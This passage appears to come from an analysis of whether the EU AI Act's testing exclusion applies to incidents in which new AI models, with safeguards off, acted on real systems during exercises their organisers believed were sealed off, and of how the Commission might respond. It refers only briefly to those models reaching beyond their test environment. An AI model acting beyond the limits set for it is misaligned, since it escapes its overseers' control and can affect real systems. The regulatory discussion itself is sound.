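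The wording of the exclusion supports arguments on both sides. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these models did act on real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. An exercise that its organisers believed was sealed off does not fit that definition well. The Commission seems to have a stronger case under the duty to assess risks, though it would have to explain why that duty applies to a model that nobody could yet buy.

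Anthropic discovered its incidents because it went looking, and a company that expects to be fined for what it finds may not look as hard. But a complete exemption would leave AI regulators with no say over tests in which the models are new and their safeguards are off. A rule that required basic isolation and prompt reporting, and punished companies mainly for neglecting those, would give regulators some say while discouraging companies less from looking for incidents.

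As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that it could do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing both companies' replies. If it opens a case and finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.
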